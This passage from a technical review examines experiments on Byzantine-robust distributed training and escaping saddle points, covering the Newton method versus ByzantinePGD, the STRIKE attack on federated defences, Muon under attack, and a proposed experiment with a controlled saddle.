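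Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained each combination of attack and defence three times, with initial learning rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and reported the best test accuracy. Choosing the rate this way offsets part of the slowdown, because a higher rate makes up for a shorter gradient.

The experiments also left out the Gaussian noise that the server adds in the theoretical version of SafeguardSGD, and relied on the natural noise of small batches to leave saddle points. In the proof, the added noise separates the two mirrored runs at a saddle. The experiments therefore don't test the escape argument, but they are good evidence that the server can identify attackers from their history.

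### Counting iterations for the distributed Newton method

In *Escaping Saddle Points in Distributed Newton's Method with Communication Efficiency*, Ghosh, Maity and colleagues (2021) ran the only one of these comparisons that includes ByzantinePGD. They used two standard classification datasets, a9a (about 32,000 data points and 123 parameters) and w8a (about 50,000 data points and 300 parameters), and divided each among 20 workers. Two, three or four of the workers were Byzantine. The Byzantine workers added Gaussian noise to their steps, trained on random or flipped labels, or sent their correct step reversed and shortened.

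One of the two losses was logistic loss, which is convex and has no saddle points. The other was a robust form of linear regression,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\!\left(\frac{(y_i-w^\top x_i)^2}{2}+1\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of data points. This loss is not convex, because the logarithm flattens out for large errors. Ghosh and colleagues don't report whether any run came near a saddle.

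In the paper's experiments, the Newton method needed at least 48.4%, 29% and 25% fewer iterations than ByzantinePGD when 10%, 15% and 20% of the workers were Byzantine, respectively. Even the smallest reduction means that ByzantinePGD needed at least 33% more iterations, so the introduction's figure of 25% more is an understatement. These counts treat one round of the Newton method as ten iterations, because each worker runs ten steps of a numerical solver before it sends anything. ByzantinePGD therefore needed at least 13 times as many rounds of communication. The two kinds of iteration involve different computations, so the percentages are a poor guide to computing time.

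ByzantinePGD ran with hand-chosen settings, which were perturbations of radius 5, an escape distance of 10, and up to ten attempts of ten steps each. The iterate therefore had to move an average of at least one unit per step to count as having escaped. Other settings could have made ByzantinePGD compare better or worse.

Both algorithms stopped when the gradient norm was small enough, so a run that the adversary trapped early at a saddle point would count as a fast success.

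If the honest workers agreed, the reversed steps could not have trapped the Newton method. With four Byzantine workers out of 20, the server dropped the six longest messages. In the worst case, it would have kept all four false steps and ten honest ones, and the average would still have been at least $(10-4)/14$, or 43%, of the honest step.

Ghosh and colleagues tested their method on one known saddle point, at the origin of $3w_1^2-3w_2^2$, and it escaped from random starting points. They mention no Byzantine workers in this test, and without such workers ordinary gradient descent would also have escaped from almost every starting point.

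### Stronger attacks and a newer optimizer

More recent attacks exploit differences between the honest workers' data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning*, observed that honest gradients often form a dense cluster some distance from their average. Their attack, STRIKE, searches for this cluster by moving from the average of the honest gradients towards their coordinate-wise median, and places the false gradients inside it. With 100 workers, 20 of them Byzantine, it selects 60 honest gradients as the cluster. The server then receives 80 gradients that lie close together and 20 honest ones that look like outliers. A defence that favours the dense group discards or discounts those 20 honest gradients instead of the false ones.

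Liu and colleagues tested STRIKE against seven defences on three image datasets. It did the most damage where they believed the honest gradients were most skewed. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, DnC, a defence that removes outliers along the direction of greatest variation, kept at least 75.4% accuracy under six older attacks but fell to 17.6% under STRIKE. On CIFAR-10, DnC's accuracy was 59.2% under STRIKE, only slightly below the 60.8% under the worst of the older attacks. Three defences that replaced each gradient with an average of its nearest neighbours still ended at about 40% accuracy on a 12-class subset of ImageNet.

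The choice of optimizer also affects accuracy. Malinovsky and colleagues simulated 20 honest workers and five Byzantine ones, giving the honest workers very different mixtures of CIFAR-10 images. The server aggregated the workers' momenta using a geometric median of small random groups. After 500 rounds, a ResNet-18 network trained with Muon reached 88.0% accuracy without an attack and 74.0% under an attack that adapted during training. The next best optimizer, which uses only the sign of each momentum entry, reached 54.3% and 41.3%.

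Both optimizers lost 13 or 14 percentage points to the attack, so Muon's lead comes mainly from learning faster in 500 rounds. Malinovsky and colleagues checked this by starting Muon and a simpler normalized method from the same trained model. Without an attack, the two ended within 0.6 points of each other. Under sign-flipping, Muon lost 1.9 points less than the simpler method. Under an attack in a fixed direction, the difference was 0.8 points, which could be chance.

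Average accuracy also hid severe damage to individual classes. Under the adaptive attack, Muon's accuracy on its worst class fell from 72.4% to 25.1%.

In one experiment, a stronger attacker could choose among four false messages after finding out what the server's rule would return. It did more harm than the milder attacks, reducing accuracy from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median and from 88.7% to 10.0%, the level of guessing, with plain averaging. Under the milder attacks, plain averaging did at least as well as the geometric median in all twelve comparisons, so those attacks were too weak to show any benefit from robust aggregation.

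The experiments broadly fit the theory of the error floor. With eight of the 25 workers Byzantine, Muon reached 90.1% accuracy when the honest workers had similar data and 69.1% when their data differed strongly. Under the adaptive attack, accuracy rose from 73.4% without momentum to 82.7% with moderate momentum (weight 0.3 on the newest gradient), but fell to 51.0% with heavier momentum (weight 0.03). Heavier momentum averages over more past gradients, which reduces noise but makes the average more out of date.

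The attacks did much less damage to a language model with 38 million parameters trained on short children's stories. With two of nine workers Byzantine, the strongest attack raised its perplexity from 1.875 to 1.938. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between for the next byte of text. Malinovsky and colleagues describe all these results as checks of the mechanism on simulated workers and don't claim worst-case security.

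### What a direct test would need

A direct test has to start near a saddle whose position and curvature the experimenter knows. The experimenter also has to control the error $\Delta$ and give the adversary a strategy that cancels the slope in the escape direction. At the point where the run ends, the experimenter has to compute $\lambda_{\min}$ from the true loss, because the adversary may have distorted the server's estimates.

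The mountain pass would be enough for a test. Each worker's data would tilt the loss slightly, so that the worker's gradient equals the true gradient plus a fixed random error with standard deviation 0.1 in each coordinate. If the server uses the coordinate-wise median and 10% of a large number of workers are Byzantine, they can shift the median by about 0.014. With $\lambda=0.1$, they should be able to trap any iterate that lies within 0.14 of the saddle along $w_2$. If the server kicks the parameters to a random point in a disc of radius 0.28, the formula of Yin and colleagues predicts that 61% of runs get stuck. A thousand runs would be enough to measure this share to within about three percentage points. With six kicks per run and enough steps after each, the share should fall to about 5%.

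Such a test would also show how much of the permitted error a minority of workers can cause. With few workers, chance differences between the honest ones would shift and distort the region where training gets stuck. Repeating the runs with random errors of the same size would separate the effect of the adversary's strategy from the effect of inaccurate gradients alone.

Muon would be a useful second case, because its steps have a fixed length however small the gradient is. Suppose it treats the two parameters of the mountain pass as separate blocks and uses no momentum. Inside the band, the adversary controls the sign of the estimated slope and can send the iterate back towards the saddle in every round. If the steps are shorter than the band's half-width, the adversary should still be able to trap the iterate there. Outside the band, the estimated slope has the correct sign, so the iterate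 moves away in full-length steps.

There seems to be no published test of this kind with Byzantine workers as of December 2026. In the nearest experiment, Qin and colleagues used only honest machines to train a neural network with two parameters, whose loss has a saddle at the origin and a minimum on either side. They first started at $(-1,1)$, on a path that descent follows straight into the saddle. The method without added noise approached the saddle, while the noisy version escaped to a minimum. When they started about $10^{-5}$ off such a path, plain descent took about 600 iterations to leave the saddle's neighbourhood and approach a minimum, and noisy descent took about 100. Replacing some of the machines with Byzantine ones would turn this into a saddle-point attack, although each machine would need its own defence because there is no server.

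Nobody knows where the saddles are in a large network, but an experimenter can examine a run that has stalled under attack. Comparing true gradients at nearby points, as Neon does, finds the direction of strongest downward curvature without computing the whole Hessian. The experimenter can also make the Byzantine workers honest and continue training, which should let the model escape a saddle but not a poor minimum. Training also resumes if the attack had only shortened the steps, so the experimenter needs both measurements to show that the model was at a saddle.
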